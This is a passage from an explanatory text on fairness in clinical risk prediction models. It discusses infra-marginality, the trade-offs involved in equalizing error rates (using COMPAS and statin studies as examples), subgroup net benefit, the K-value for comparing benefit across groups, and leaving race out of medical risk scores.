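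| Accuracy | 89% | 76% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 | 111 | 556 |

Given what they knew, the doctors made the right treatment decision for everyone in both groups, even though the model has worse sensitivity and AUC in group X and worse accuracy and a higher false positive rate in group Y. The 30 missed cases in group X are spread among 900 people with risks of 2% or 5%, and treating all 900 to reach them would do more harm than good.

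Net benefit also differs, because more people in group Y need treatment. No policy based on these risks could achieve more than 111 in group X, so this gap is not a fault in the model either.

### Infra-marginality

Economists and statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. The margin is the risk at which the decision changes. Checking whether doctors hold two groups to the same standard requires looking at people near the margin, for example to see whether treatment starts at 10% risk in one group and 15% in the other. Sensitivity and the false positive rate also count everyone far from the margin, so they largely reflect the shape of each group's risk distribution.

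*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies the idea to algorithms, mainly to COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate in Broward County, Florida, was higher for Black defendants than for White ones, and many readers concluded that the score was biased. In the same data, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. With rates that far apart, an accurate but imperfect score that uses the same cut-off for both groups will normally produce different false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own risk model to the data and found that it ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White ones.

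They also show that a group's false positive rate can fall without any gain for its members. They combined low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and assigned them all the average risk, which discarded information. The false positive rate fell, and it matched the rate for White defendants once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. Judges would then have detained people because of bad luck rather than because they were dangerous.

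The false positive rate also falls if more low-risk people enter the data. For example, it would drop if a clinic began to score many healthy young adults, even though no patient's treatment had changed.

### The price of closing a gap

The only way to equalize sensitivity in groups X and Y without changing the model is to move the cut-offs. The table shows the net benefit per 10,000 people for three ways of doing this.

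| Policy | Sensitivity, X | Sensitivity, Y | Net benefit, X | Net benefit, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 10% in both groups | 40% | 80% | 111 | 556 |
| Also treat people at 5% in X | 80% | 80% | **−111** | 556 |
| Stop treating people at 20% in Y | 40% | 40% | 111 | **333** |
| Do half of each, choosing people at random | 60% | 60% | **0** | **444** |

None of these changes benefits any group. Using a 5% treatment threshold in group X doubles the model's sensitivity there but leaves the group worse off than if doctors treated no one in it. Splitting the adjustment between the groups reduces true positives by 111 per 10,000 people in each.

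Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate a similar loss in Broward County. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which puts the threshold at 25%. Equalizing false positive rates with the smallest loss then means detaining Black defendants from a risk of 31% and White defendants from 17%. (The paper prints these two figures reversed, but its discussion only makes sense in this order.) Judges would jail some White defendants whose risk is below 25%, and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it and whose likely victims mostly live in the same community.

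Moving a cut-off doesn't change the AUC, and if the model already makes the best use of its inputs, no training method can raise the AUC in group X above 0.72. The only way left to close the gap is to make predictions worse in group Y. Suppose the model gave the people in group Y at 5% and those at 20% their average risk of 12.5%. It would still be calibrated, and the AUC in group Y would fall from 0.82 to 0.78, which closes about a third of the gap. But net benefit would fall from 556 to 444 because doctors would now treat the 200 people at 5%, and group X would be no better off.

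### An experiment with statins

Real models are imperfect, so training them for equality between groups might still help, for example by improving predictions for a group that ordinary training serves poorly. Pfohl and colleagues tested this with models of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, using insurance records of about 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. The estimated ten-year rate of these events ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients, and was 20% among people with type 2 diabetes.

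About 82% of the patients had incomplete ten-year records because they had left the insurer, died or started a statin. To compensate, the researchers gave more weight to patients who had complete records but had been likely to drop out. They compared different ways of training a model.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Fits one model to everyone by minimizing log loss |
| Separate models | Fits one model to each group |
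| Equal AUC or equal log loss | Adds a penalty when a group's figure differs from the whole population's |
| Worst-group training | Keeps giving more weight to the groups with the worst AUC or log loss |
| Equal error rates | Adds a penalty when people with the same outcome get differently distributed risks in different groups, which pulls sensitivity and the false positive rate together |

The researchers grouped patients by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by both combined. For every method except equal error rates, they also looked at patients with and without diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

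Pfohl and colleagues calculated net benefit at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which American guidelines used at the time. They measured it in heart attacks and strokes prevented, minus the harm of treatment on the same scale. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's risk by 27.5%, a figure they derived from trials in which each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol cut risk by 22%. A moderate dose lowers LDL by about 43%, or 1.29 mmol/L for the average patient in their data, and 1 − 0.78^1.29 is 0.275. Their net benefit is ordinary net benefit multiplied by 0.275 × (1 − t), where t is the threshold, so a true positive counts as about 0.25 events at the 7.5% threshold and 0.22 at 20%.

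Ordinary training usually gave every group its highest AUC. Separate models came close in the larger groups, while the penalties and worst-group training did no better and were typically much worse. No method consistently gave more net benefit than ordinary training. Separate models and worst-group training on the AUC brought small gains in some groups, but these came from better calibration. When the researchers moved each model's cut-off to correct for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

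Under ordinary training, Black patients had the highest sensitivity and false positive rate and Asian patients the lowest, in line with how common the disease was in each group. As the penalty on error rates grew, these differences shrank towards zero, as intended. But a strong penalty also left the model underfitted, with predictions too close to the average, and net benefit fell in every group.

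Most of this loss came from miscalibration rather than poorer ranking, so moving the cut-offs recovered most of it. Moving them also brought back the gaps in error rates, which were then at least as large as under ordinary training. A mild penalty did little harm. At the 20% threshold, net benefit seemed to rise slightly, because the ordinary model overestimated risk somewhat and the penalty happened to correct this.

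The experiment is large and tests the question directly, but it covers one disease in insured Americans. The models had race, ethnicity and sex among their inputs, which helps ordinary training fit each group. The researchers also assumed that records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in all groups, that statins work equally well in all groups, and that there are enough statins for everyone.

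### Better parity without better outcomes

The UTICalc calculator estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is 2% or more, the doctor takes a urine sample through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. In 2022 its developers replaced race in the model with the duration of the fever and earlier infections. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. The difference in sensitivity between Black and other children was significantly smaller with the new version, which was the aim of the revision.

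They then built a decision tree that followed each child through catheterization, antibiotics and possible complications, with utilities based on what each path would cost an insurer or a patient. Of 112 Black children, 27 were newly recommended for a catheter and 7 no longer were. Of 180 other children, 8 were newly recommended and 35 no longer were. But average expected utility fell only slightly, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale where higher is better.

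Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not bring fairer outcomes, but their evidence for this is thin. The gap in expected utility between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007. They report that this change was far from significant (p = 0.44), which is hard to reconcile with its small reported standard deviation (0.0027). Their utilities also measure money rather than health. A safer reading is that sensitivity clearly became more equal, while the benefit to children did not change measurably.

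### Distrusted records and scarce treatments

The argument against equal metrics depends, among other things, on the predicted risks being correct. That is doubtful when the outcome data are biased, for example because doctors miss a disease more often in one group. A model can then match the records perfectly and still underestimate that group's risk. Equalizing sensitivity doesn't solve this, since sensitivity is calculated from the same records. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) consider it more appropriate in this case to use metrics that ignore recorded outcomes, such as the share of each group that gets treated. But if the disease really is more common in one group, even a perfect model would fail a test of equal treatment rates. Pfohl and colleagues would rather look for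 an outcome measure that is equally accurate in all groups.

A gap in AUC can also be a sign that a model is calibrated but uninformative for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges loan applicants only by their postcode. Its risk estimates can be calibrated for both Black and White applicants even though the bank turns down creditworthy people who live in poor areas. If the model gave everyone in group X a risk of 5%, it would be calibrated, but doctors would treat nobody and the group would lose its 111 true positives per 10,000. The problem would show up as an AUC of 0.5 but would not be visible on a calibration plot. So a low AUC in one group is a good reason to look for better predictors for that group, though it doesn't show that any exist.

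The other main case for equal metrics applies when everyone wants the same result. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a decision *polar* if people generally prefer one result whatever their risk, as when hospitals allocate scarce organs or places in a care programme. In a *non-polar* decision, such as whether to prescribe a statin, the aim is to balance benefit and harm for the same person. A person whose risk is 2% is better off without the drug, so a group that gets fewer statins because its members are at lower risk has not lost any benefit. Paulus and Kent argue that concerns about fairness apply specifically to polar decisions, while the concern in non-polar ones is that biased predictions can lead to worse decisions for some groups.

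The gap in sensitivity would be harder to dismiss if groups X and Y were competing for places in a programme that would help all 2,000 people. In group X, 60% of the people who go on to have the outcome (30 people) would be turned away, compared with 20% in group Y. Those 30 people would have wanted a place and benefited from it.

Detention is also polar, since hardly any defendant wants to go to jail, however high their risk. The defendant bears the harm and other people get the benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel's claim that equal false positive rates harm both groups therefore depends on assuming that the benefits of detention go mostly to the defendant's own community. They support this with evidence that most victims of violent crime know the offender. Statins don't require this assumption because the patient gets both the harm and the benefit, so the argument is stronger for preventive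 medicine than for the courts, where they mainly apply it.

A capacity limit makes a non-polar decision polar. When there are too few lung scans for everyone above the threshold, scanning one person means not scanning another who would also have benefited, so sharing the scans becomes a question of fairness between people. Equal sensitivity is one possible standard, but it conflicts with others that sound just as fair. If both groups had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 24%, about 27% of the people selected in group Y would have the outcome, but only about 15% in group X. Scans in group X would then find far fewer cancers per scan. When prevalence differs, an imperfect model can't equalize sensitivity, the false positive rate and the share of selected people who have the outcome.

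### What the 2026 review advises

In a review published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026, Matos and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 for metrics of fairness in clinical prediction models. They extracted 63 metrics from 42 studies, and only 19 of these were designed for health care. Of the 63, 48 compare performance between groups and 15 ignore outcomes. More than half depend on a particular cut-off. The only one that measures clinical utility is the subgroup net benefit of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, which adds a group's disease burden and the effect of treatment to the ordinary net benefit formula.

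The review's preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), rates the metrics in detail. The table lists its recommendations on the main ones.

| Advice | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Recommended under conditions | AUC, if paired with calibration; the share treated among people with the same legitimate risk factors; subgroup net benefit |
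| Use with caution | Summaries of calibration, with a calibration plot for each group; sensitivity and the false positive rate, reported together; Brier score and log loss |
| Inadvisable | Equalized odds (sensitivity and the false positive rate combined in one criterion); accuracy; F1; area under the precision-recall curve |

Equalized odds is widely used but gets the lowest rating. It is also the criterion behind the error-rate penalty in the statin experiment. The preprint describes measures of clinical utility as arguably the most important in a clinical setting, and recommends a decision curve for each group. It also advises developers to aim for a minimum acceptable performance in every group rather than equality regardless of the consequences, because a difference in a metric does not necessarily matter to patients.

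How much this helps depends on the measure used for the minimum. If a hospital required an AUC of at least 0.75 in every group, it would reject the model for group X, where the AUC is 0.72, even though doctors could not make better decisions for that group with the information they have. A minimum based on net benefit avoids this by requiring the model to do at least as well in each group as the better of treating everyone and treating no one. The better default has a net benefit of 0 in both X and Y, and the model meets that minimum in each.

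## Comparing and adding up benefit across groups

Net benefit shows which policy is best for a group, but not how healthy the group is. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0 in both group A and group B, even though 800 of every 10,000 people in A and 2,000 of every 10,000 in B will then have the outcome. To find out whether a model widens or narrows the difference in health between the groups, an analyst needs a measure that includes the harm from the disease itself.

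A true positive can be worth more in one group than in another, for example because the treatment works better there. The policy with the highest total net benefit across groups may then not do the most good.

### Putting the disease back into the formula

The earlier formula for expected utility per person was

U = (a − c)·NB + (c − d)·prevalence + d.

The last two terms drop out of comparisons within one population, but they differ between groups because prevalence does. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore keep them. They divide the whole formula by d − c, which is how much worse it is to have the outcome untreated than not to have it:

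U/(d − c) = NB × (a − c)/(d − c) − prevalence + d/(d − c).

The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so they set c to 0 and d to 1. The last term becomes 1, and the result is *subgroup net benefit*:

sNB = 1 − prevalence + λ × NB, where λ = (a − c)/(d − c).

The first part, 1 − prevalence, is the share of the group who would stay free of the disease without treatment. The second part, λ × NB, is what the policy adds. A group in which nobody gets the disease scores 1, and a group in which everybody gets it and nobody is treated scores 0. A rise in the score of 10 per 10,000 is equivalent to preventing the disease in 10 of every 10,000 people.

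λ is the value of treating someone who has the outcome, as a fraction of the value of not having it at all. It would be 1 for a perfect cure and 0 for a useless treatment. For preventive treatments, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose using the relative risk reduction, so a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks has a λ of 0.25.

Screening doesn't prevent the cancers it finds, so λ is calculated from a related event, such as death from the cancer. If 50% of people with an undetected cancer died of it and 40% of people with a detected one did, λ would be (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. This assumes that people without the cancer can't have the related event, and that early detection reduces the other harms of the disease by the same proportion.

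The relative risk reduction overestimates λ by the factor of 1/(1 − t) given earlier. The error is negligible at a threshold of 1.5% but noticeable at 15%.

### A smaller gap can be worse for everyone

Suppose the treatment in the example with groups A and B prevents a quarter of the outcomes, so that λ is 0.25. The table shows sNB per 10,000 people. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Everyone |
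|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 9,200 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 8,960 |
| Treat all | 9,144 | 8,278 | **867** | 8,971 |
| Old model for everyone | 9,275 | 8,300 | 975 | 9,080 |
| New model for everyone | 9,300 | 8,225 | 1,075 | 9,085 |
| New model for A, old model for B | 9,300 | 8,300 | 1,000 | **9,100** |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the groups is 0.12 without treatment, 0.0975 with the old model and 0.1075 with the new one. Both models narrow the gap because both help group B more than group A, but replacing the old model with the new one widens it again.

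But the size of the gap is a poor guide to which policy to choose. Treating everyone has the smallest gap, yet it is worse for both groups than the old model, and worse for group A than treating no one. The best policy for both groups uses the new model for A and the old one for B. It has a larger gap than using the old model for everyone, because group A gains and group B's net benefit does not change.

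Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore aim to raise the sNB of the group where it is lowest, not to equalize sNB for its own sake. They look at the gap between groups only to check whether it narrowed because that group did better.

### Diabetes risk and ethnicity

Their first study used the UK Biobank diabetes data described earlier to examine referrals to a diet and exercise programme for people at risk. They set the threshold at a five-year risk of 15%, in line with how British doctors use an existing diabetes score. They used 0.58 for λ, the relative risk reduction in an American trial of such a programme. The table shows sNB per 10,000 people for a model that includes ethnicity.

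| Group | Refer no one | Use the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group, and the groups with the most diabetes gained the most. The gap between white and Asian participants shrank by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), or about 11%.

Even a perfect prediction model, with a net benefit equal to the prevalence in each group, would shrink the gap only by the fraction λ, from 421 to 177 per 10,000. The rest would remain because the programme fails to prevent 42% of cases.

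For Asian participants, the model without ethnicity as an input had an sNB 32 per 10,000 lower (16 to 49) than the model with it, a loss of more than half the benefit. The model without ethnicity underestimated their risk, so doctors following it would have referred too few of them. A calibration check would also have revealed the error, but sNB measures the resulting harm, equivalent to 32 more cases of diabetes for every 10,000 Asian participants.

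All the models gave predictions that were too extreme for Asian, Black and other minority participants, so recalibration might have increased the gains. With the stricter λ of 0.49 (0.58 × 0.85), every gain would be about 15% smaller, and the gain for Asian participants would be 47 instead of 55.

For comparison, the researchers also calculated the effect of referring a random 5% of people. It narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants but made both groups worse off than if nobody had been referred. The arithmetic is simple. Referring a random share q of a group changes its sNB by

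λ × q × (prevalence − t)/(1 − t).

This is negative in every group with a prevalence below the threshold, but less negative where the disease is more common. With q at 5%, white participants lose 44 per 10,000 and Asian participants 30, so the gap narrows by 14. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues report 25, which is what the formula gives without λ. Referring everyone would narrow the gap more, from 421 to about 130 per 10,000, but white participants would lose 888 per 10,000 and Asian participants 600.

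These losses depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58, one unnecessary referral counts as much harm as a tenth of a case of diabetes. That seems far too much for a programme of diet and exercise, so the threshold probably reflects the programme's cost as well as the burden on the person referred. If so, part of the harm counted against each group is money that someone else pays.

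### Sharing too few lung scans

The second study, on lung cancer screening at the 1.5% threshold, covered 480,488 people and used a λ of 0.20 for deaths from lung cancer. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues divided the cohort into fifths by the Townsend score, a British measure of social and economic deprivation. In the most deprived fifth, 19% of people smoked and about 67 per 10,000 developed lung cancer, compared with 6% and about 25 per 10,000 in the least deprived fifth.

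Screening raised sNB in every deprivation fifth. The gain was 5.0 per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 5.8), 2.1 in the next and about 1 in the others. The gap between the most and least deprived fifths shrank from 42 to 38. Neither adding deprivation to the model nor training a separate model for each fifth made a meaningful difference. Rescanning a random 5% of people narrowed the gaps slightly but harmed every group.

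If there are enough scans for everyone above the threshold, maximizing the total benefit does not conflict with benefiting the worst-off group. The researchers then assumed there were scans for only 3% of people, and then only 1%. They tried different cut-offs, from 1.5% to 10%, for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else.

Some combinations can be ruled out because another combination within the same limit is at least as good for both the total and the most deprived fifth, and better for one of them. The remaining combinations form a trade-off curve, or *Pareto front*, which runs from the combination with the highest total to the one that is best for the most deprived fifth but has a lower total.

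| Limit | Range of sNB for everyone | Range of sNB in the most deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 0.8 per 10,000 | 4.2 per 10,000 |
| 1% of people | 0.7 per 10,000 | 2.8 per 10,000 |

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the differences in the total as very small and those in the most deprived fifth as relatively large, but the two columns cover different numbers of people. In a cohort of this size, moving from one end of the 3% curve to the other would give the 96,000 people in the most deprived fifth the equivalent of 40 fewer lung cancers, and the other 384,000 people the equivalent of 79 more. With the 1% limit, the figures are 27 and 60. Over the whole curve, the other four fifths lose roughly twice as much as the most deprived fifth gains.

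At the start of the curve, a health service can favour the most deprived group with much less loss of total benefit than further along. Suppose the limit pushes the cut-off up to 3% for everyone. Moving a scan from someone at 3% in a richer area to someone at 2.9% in the most deprived fifth loses almost nothing, because the two people benefit almost equally. If the cut-offs move apart to 4% and 2%, the person who misses out loses (4 − 1.5)/98.5 = 0.025 of a true positive, five times the 0.005 gained by the person who gets the scan.

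### The total against the worst-off group

A decision about where to stop on such a curve requires a view on how much extra weight the worst-off group should have. The simplest rule is

welfare = (1 − w) × the average for everyone + w × the figure for the worst-off group.

The weight w ranges from 0, where only the total matters, to 1, where only the worst-off group matters. In the lung study, the end of the 3% curve that favours the most deprived fifth is better than the other end if 4.2w > 0.8(1 − w), which means w must be above 16%. With the 1% limit, w must be above 20%. This weight is in addition to the weight the most deprived fifth already has in the average as a fifth of the population.

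The same rule applies if a health service must use either the old or the new model for both groups A and B. The new model raises the average sNB by 5 per 10,000 but lowers group B's by 75 per 10,000. Anyone who gives the worst-off group an extra weight w of more than about 6% should keep the old model. If the service can use the better model in each group, the choice of w hardly matters.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) uses a rule of this form for individual patients who need ventilators, except that the weight w on the worst-off patient rises with the level of welfare that the policy achieves. When ventilators are very scarce, the planner mostly tries to maximize overall benefit, and as the shortage eases, the planner cares more about the worst-off. Welfare and the weight depend on each other, so finding them requires solving an equation. It is debatable whether scarcity should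 make a planner care less about the worst-off, and someone who thinks it should make the planner care more could let w fall as welfare rises.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that a health service can also avoid part of the choice by paying for more scans. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares this with improving the model. Its *prediction-access ratio* equals 1 when a small increase in the number of people a programme can screen helps reach the worst-off as much as an equally small increase in R², the share of variation the model explains.

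"Worst-off" has a narrow meaning in all the sNB figures. If nobody is treated, the group with the lowest sNB is the one with the highest prevalence of the disease being predicted. Setting d to 1 in every group also assumes that people without the disease are equally well off in each group. In the lung study, 3.3% of people in the most deprived fifth had emphysema, compared with 1.1% in the least deprived, so the difference in health between these fifths is larger than the 42 per 10,000 from lung cancer alone.

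Anderson and colleagues object that net benefit measures, including sNB, do not allow for risk aversion, such as a patient's willingness to accept a worse average result to avoid a small chance of a very bad one. The four utilities can include this preference if someone asks patients about it, but a λ taken from a trial's relative risk reduction does not, because it weights every prevented event equally.

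### When a true positive is worth more in one group

Researchers previously calculated overall net benefit by averaging the groups' net benefits, weighted by group size. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that this average can lead to the wrong policy if a − c, the value of treating someone who has the outcome, differs between groups.

The example uses an invented disease and a quality-of-life scale from 0 to 100. Treatment helps people with the disease more in group 1 than in group 2, and unnecessary treatment does less harm in group 2.

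| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (a) | 94 | 79 |
| False positive (b) | 96 | 97 |
| False negative (c) | 34 | 34 |
| True negative (d) | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit of treating someone with the disease (a − c) | 60 | 45 |
| Harm of treating someone without it (d − b) | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The harm is one fifteenth of the benefit in both groups, so both have the same threshold. Each group has 100,000 people, and half of them have the disease. A model finds 90% of the cases in group 1 and 98% in group 2, and it correctly identifies 98% of the healthy people in both. The best default policy is to treat everyone.

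| Group | Net benefit per 10,000, model | Net benefit per 10,000, treat all | Quality of life, model | Quality of life, treat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,493 | **4,667** | 93.96 | **95.00** |
| 2 | **4,893** | 4,667 | **89.02** | 88.00 |
| Both | **4,693** | 4,667 | 91.49 | **91.50** |

Within each group, net benefit and quality of life agree on the better policy. For the two groups together they disagree. By net benefit, the model is better by 27 true positives per 10,000 people, and by quality of life, treating everyone is slightly better. (The paper gives the totals as 182.98 and 183, which are the sums of the two groups' averages. Dividing by two gives the figures per person.)

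The model loses 173 true positives per 10,000 in group 1, where each is worth 60 points, and gains 227 in group 2, where each is worth 45. Wang and colleagues compare this to an importer who loses $240,000 in March and makes $250,000 in June. The importer is $10,000 ahead in dollars. But if gold cost $92 a gram in March and $108 in June, the loss was worth about 2,600 grams and the gain about 2,300, so the importer is behind in gold.

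The disagreement in this example is about a difference of 0.01 points of quality of life per person, which nobody would notice. Treating everyone in group 1 and using the model in group 2 would give an average of 92.01, about half a point more than either policy applied to both groups.

### The inconsistency region and the K-value

Write x for the change in net benefit in group 1 when a new policy replaces an old one, and y for the change in group 2. The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and k₁ and k₂ are their values of a − c. Within a group, the change in utility is k times the change in net benefit. For the whole population, this means that

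- overall net benefit rises if n₁x + n₂y is above 0
- overall utility rises if n₁k₁x + n₂k₂y is above 0.

If x and y have the same sign, both sums have that sign too, so differences in k can change the size of the overall gain but not its direction. The two sums can have opposite signs only if one group gains and the other loses.

Suppose group 1 loses and group 2 gains, so x is negative and y positive. Overall net benefit rises if group 2's total gain, n₂y, is larger than group 1's total loss, −n₁x. Overall utility rises if n₂k₂y is larger than −n₁k₁x, which is the same as saying that k₁/k₂ is smaller than

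K = −n₂y/(n₁x).

Wang and colleagues call this the *K-value*. It is group 2's total gain divided by group 1's total loss, both in true positives. Net benefit and utility favour different policies exactly when K lies between 1 and k₁/k₂. In the quality-of-life example, K is 227/173 = 1.31 and k₁/k₂ is 60/45 = 1.33, so K is just inside that range.

Replacing the old model with the new one gains 80 true positives in group A and loses 60 in group B, so K is 80/60 = 1.33. If a true positive is worth over a third more in group B than in group A, the old model is better for the population as a whole, even though its overall net benefit is lower. An analyst who doesn't know the exact values can still judge whether a difference of a third is plausible.

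On a graph of y against x, the two measures disagree between two straight lines through the origin, with slopes −n₁/n₂ and −n₁k₁/(n₂k₂). Wang and colleagues call this area the *inconsistency region*. It is widest when the groups are similar in size and k differs greatly between them. If a true positive is worth twice as much in group 1 and the groups are equally large, the angle between the lines is 18 degrees. If group 1 is instead ten times as large as group 2, the angle is 3 degrees, because group 1 then determines the result on either measure. In simulations with prevalences of 30% and 50%, the measures also disagreed more often at thresholds far from the prevalence.

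A small group can therefore rarely make overall net benefit misleading about the total, but it can still be worse off under the policy. Wang and colleagues recommend looking first at groups that are large or likely to have a different a − c, and also at minority groups for fairness. Vickers and colleagues advise starting with the whole population because subgroup data are often scarce. With three or more groups, there is no single K-value, so the analyst has to try plausible values of k for each group and see whether the sign of the total changes.

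### SCORE2 and the effect of statins in women

Estimating k requires evidence about the treatment. For a diagnostic model, k is the benefit of treatment among people who have the disease, which trials in confirmed patients measure directly. For a model that predicts future events, nobody knows in advance who would have one, so a trial measures the average benefit across all participants. If treatment helps only people who would otherwise have had the event, the average reduction in risk is k times the risk without treatment, so k equals the relative risk reduction.

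Wang and colleagues apply this to their comparison of SCORE2 with treating everyone at a 3% threshold. With equal numbers of men and women, K is the gain in women divided by the loss in men, or 0.00345/0.00160 = 2.156. SCORE2 is therefore better overall unless statins are more than 2.156 times as effective at preventing events in men as in women.

The drug's estimated relative risk reduction is 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.867. This ratio is below K, so SCORE2 is better overall by both net benefit and utility. If the reduction in women were 12% instead, the ratio would be 2.333 and treating everyone would be better by utility.

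The two estimates come from *Efficacy and safety of LDL-lowering therapy among men and women* (Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, 2015), which pooled individual data on 174,149 people in 27 trials. They are for people with no known vascular disease, per 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol. The ratio would reach K if the risk reduction in women were 13%. The 99% confidence interval for women runs from 0% to 28%, so by that interval alone the conclusion is not secure.

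But the rest of the evidence suggests that the true ratio is lower than 1.867. The reduction was 22% in men and 16% in women across all the trials, and 35% and 26% among people with a five-year risk below 10%. Both ratios are about 1.4. The trialists conclude that statins work comparably well in men and women at similar risk. If that is right, K is far outside the plausible range and the pooled result holds.

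The overall difference between using SCORE2 and treating everyone is also tiny. Multiplying each sex's change in net benefit by its relative risk reduction gives SCORE2 an advantage of 0.35 heart attacks and strokes per 10,000 people, or about one per 29,000. If the relative risk reduction for women were the hypothetical 12%, treating everyone would have an advantage of 0.17 per 10,000. In both cases, the differences within each sex matter more than the overall difference.

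The calculation also assumes that the 3% threshold is right for both sexes. The threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction, so if the drug works about half as well in women, a common threshold implies that it also does about half as much harm to them. If the harm were the same for both sexes and 3% were right for men, the threshold for women would be 0.03 × 0.28/0.15 = 5.6%. An analyst would then have to recount the true and false positives among women at 5.6%, and the gain of 34.5 per 10,000 would no longer apply. A real difference in how well a treatment works often changes the threshold too, and the K-value applies only when the threshold stays the same.

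### Different utilities and subgroup net benefit

Wang and colleagues show that other versions of net benefit have the same problem. Net benefit for the untreated has it if d − b, the harm of an unnecessary treatment, differs between groups, and sNB has it if d − c differs.

Still, sNB has an advantage when the groups differ only in how well the treatment works. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow each group its own λ and threshold, and the population's sNB is still the average of the groups' sNBs, weighted by size. In the quality-of-life example, d − c is 66 in both groups, so λ is 60/66 = 0.91 in group 1 and 45/66 = 0.68 in group 2. Average sNB is then slightly higher for treating everyone than for using the model, which agrees with quality of life. With the same λ in both groups, sNB would favour the model, as ordinary net benefit does.

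The difficulty remains when the disease is worse in one group. A 50-year-old may lose many more years of life to a heart attack than an 80-year-old, so d − c is larger for the younger person. Averaging sNB over both ages counts the two heart attacks equally. This also affects comparisons between the age groups, because a gap of 100 per 10,000 in sNB means 100 more cases but not necessarily the same loss of health. To correct for this, the analyst would have to multiply each group's sNB by its own d − c, measured for example in years of life in good health, before comparing or adding.

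### Recalibration can remove the conflict

When a model is worse than a default policy in one group, the cause is often miscalibration. Recalibrating the model within each group should make it at least as good as both defaults in every group, apart from chance. Differences in a − c between groups then cannot reverse the overall result.

SCORE2 is a plausible case. The net benefit figures come from *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024), which tested several scores on health records from England. SCORE2 somewhat underestimated risk there, but the main outcome also included angina and transient ischaemic attacks (brief strokes that leave no lasting damage), which SCORE2 was not designed to predict. Its calibration improved when the researchers used an outcome closer to the one it predicts. Some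 of the apparent harm to men may therefore come from testing SCORE2 against a broader outcome than its own.

Recalibration may not settle which of two models is better, even where the data for it exist. Both models can be well calibrated in every group while one is better at ranking men by risk and the other at ranking women. Switching models then benefits one group and harms the other, and the result for the population can again depend on how much a true positive is worth in each. Doctors don't need to know these values if they can use the better model for each sex.

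## Leaving race out of medical risk models: accuracy lost and benefit lost

To use the best policy for each group, a doctor must know which group a patient belongs to. Few people object to using age or sex for this, but many object to using race, and since 2019 American medical societies have reconsidered many of the formulas that include it. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, heart risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from their calculators, one for chest surgery and the other for fractures due to osteoporosis, because doing so would have reduced accuracy most for underserved groups.

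A race-aware model uses race and ethnicity as inputs, unlike a race-unaware model. Most studies of leaving them out measure how much accuracy the model loses. The loss of benefit is usually much smaller, at least when there is enough treatment for everyone who would gain from it.

### Three diseases with and without race

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared risk models with and without race for three diseases. They started from American scores that use race and took a standard threshold for each.

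| Disease | Score | Threshold | Decision | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | Pooled cohort equations (2013), ten-year risk | 7.5% | Statin | Adults aged 40 to 79 with no statin use or cardiovascular disease |
| Breast cancer | Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, five-year risk | 1.67% | Preventive drug such as tamoxifen | Women aged 35 or older |
| Lung cancer | Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, five-year risk | 2% | CT scan | Participants in a screening trial |

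The data for heart disease and breast cancer came from NHANES, a national health survey, for 2011 to 2018. The lung cancer data came from about 54,000 people in a trial that began in 2002. About 90% of them were White, so the researchers reweighted them to match the age, sex and racial mix of Americans aged 40 to 80. NHANES doesn't record how many of a woman's close relatives had breast cancer, so the researchers assigned this number at random, using national rates for each racial group.

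They lacked the data to train new models without race. Instead, they averaged race out of the existing scores:

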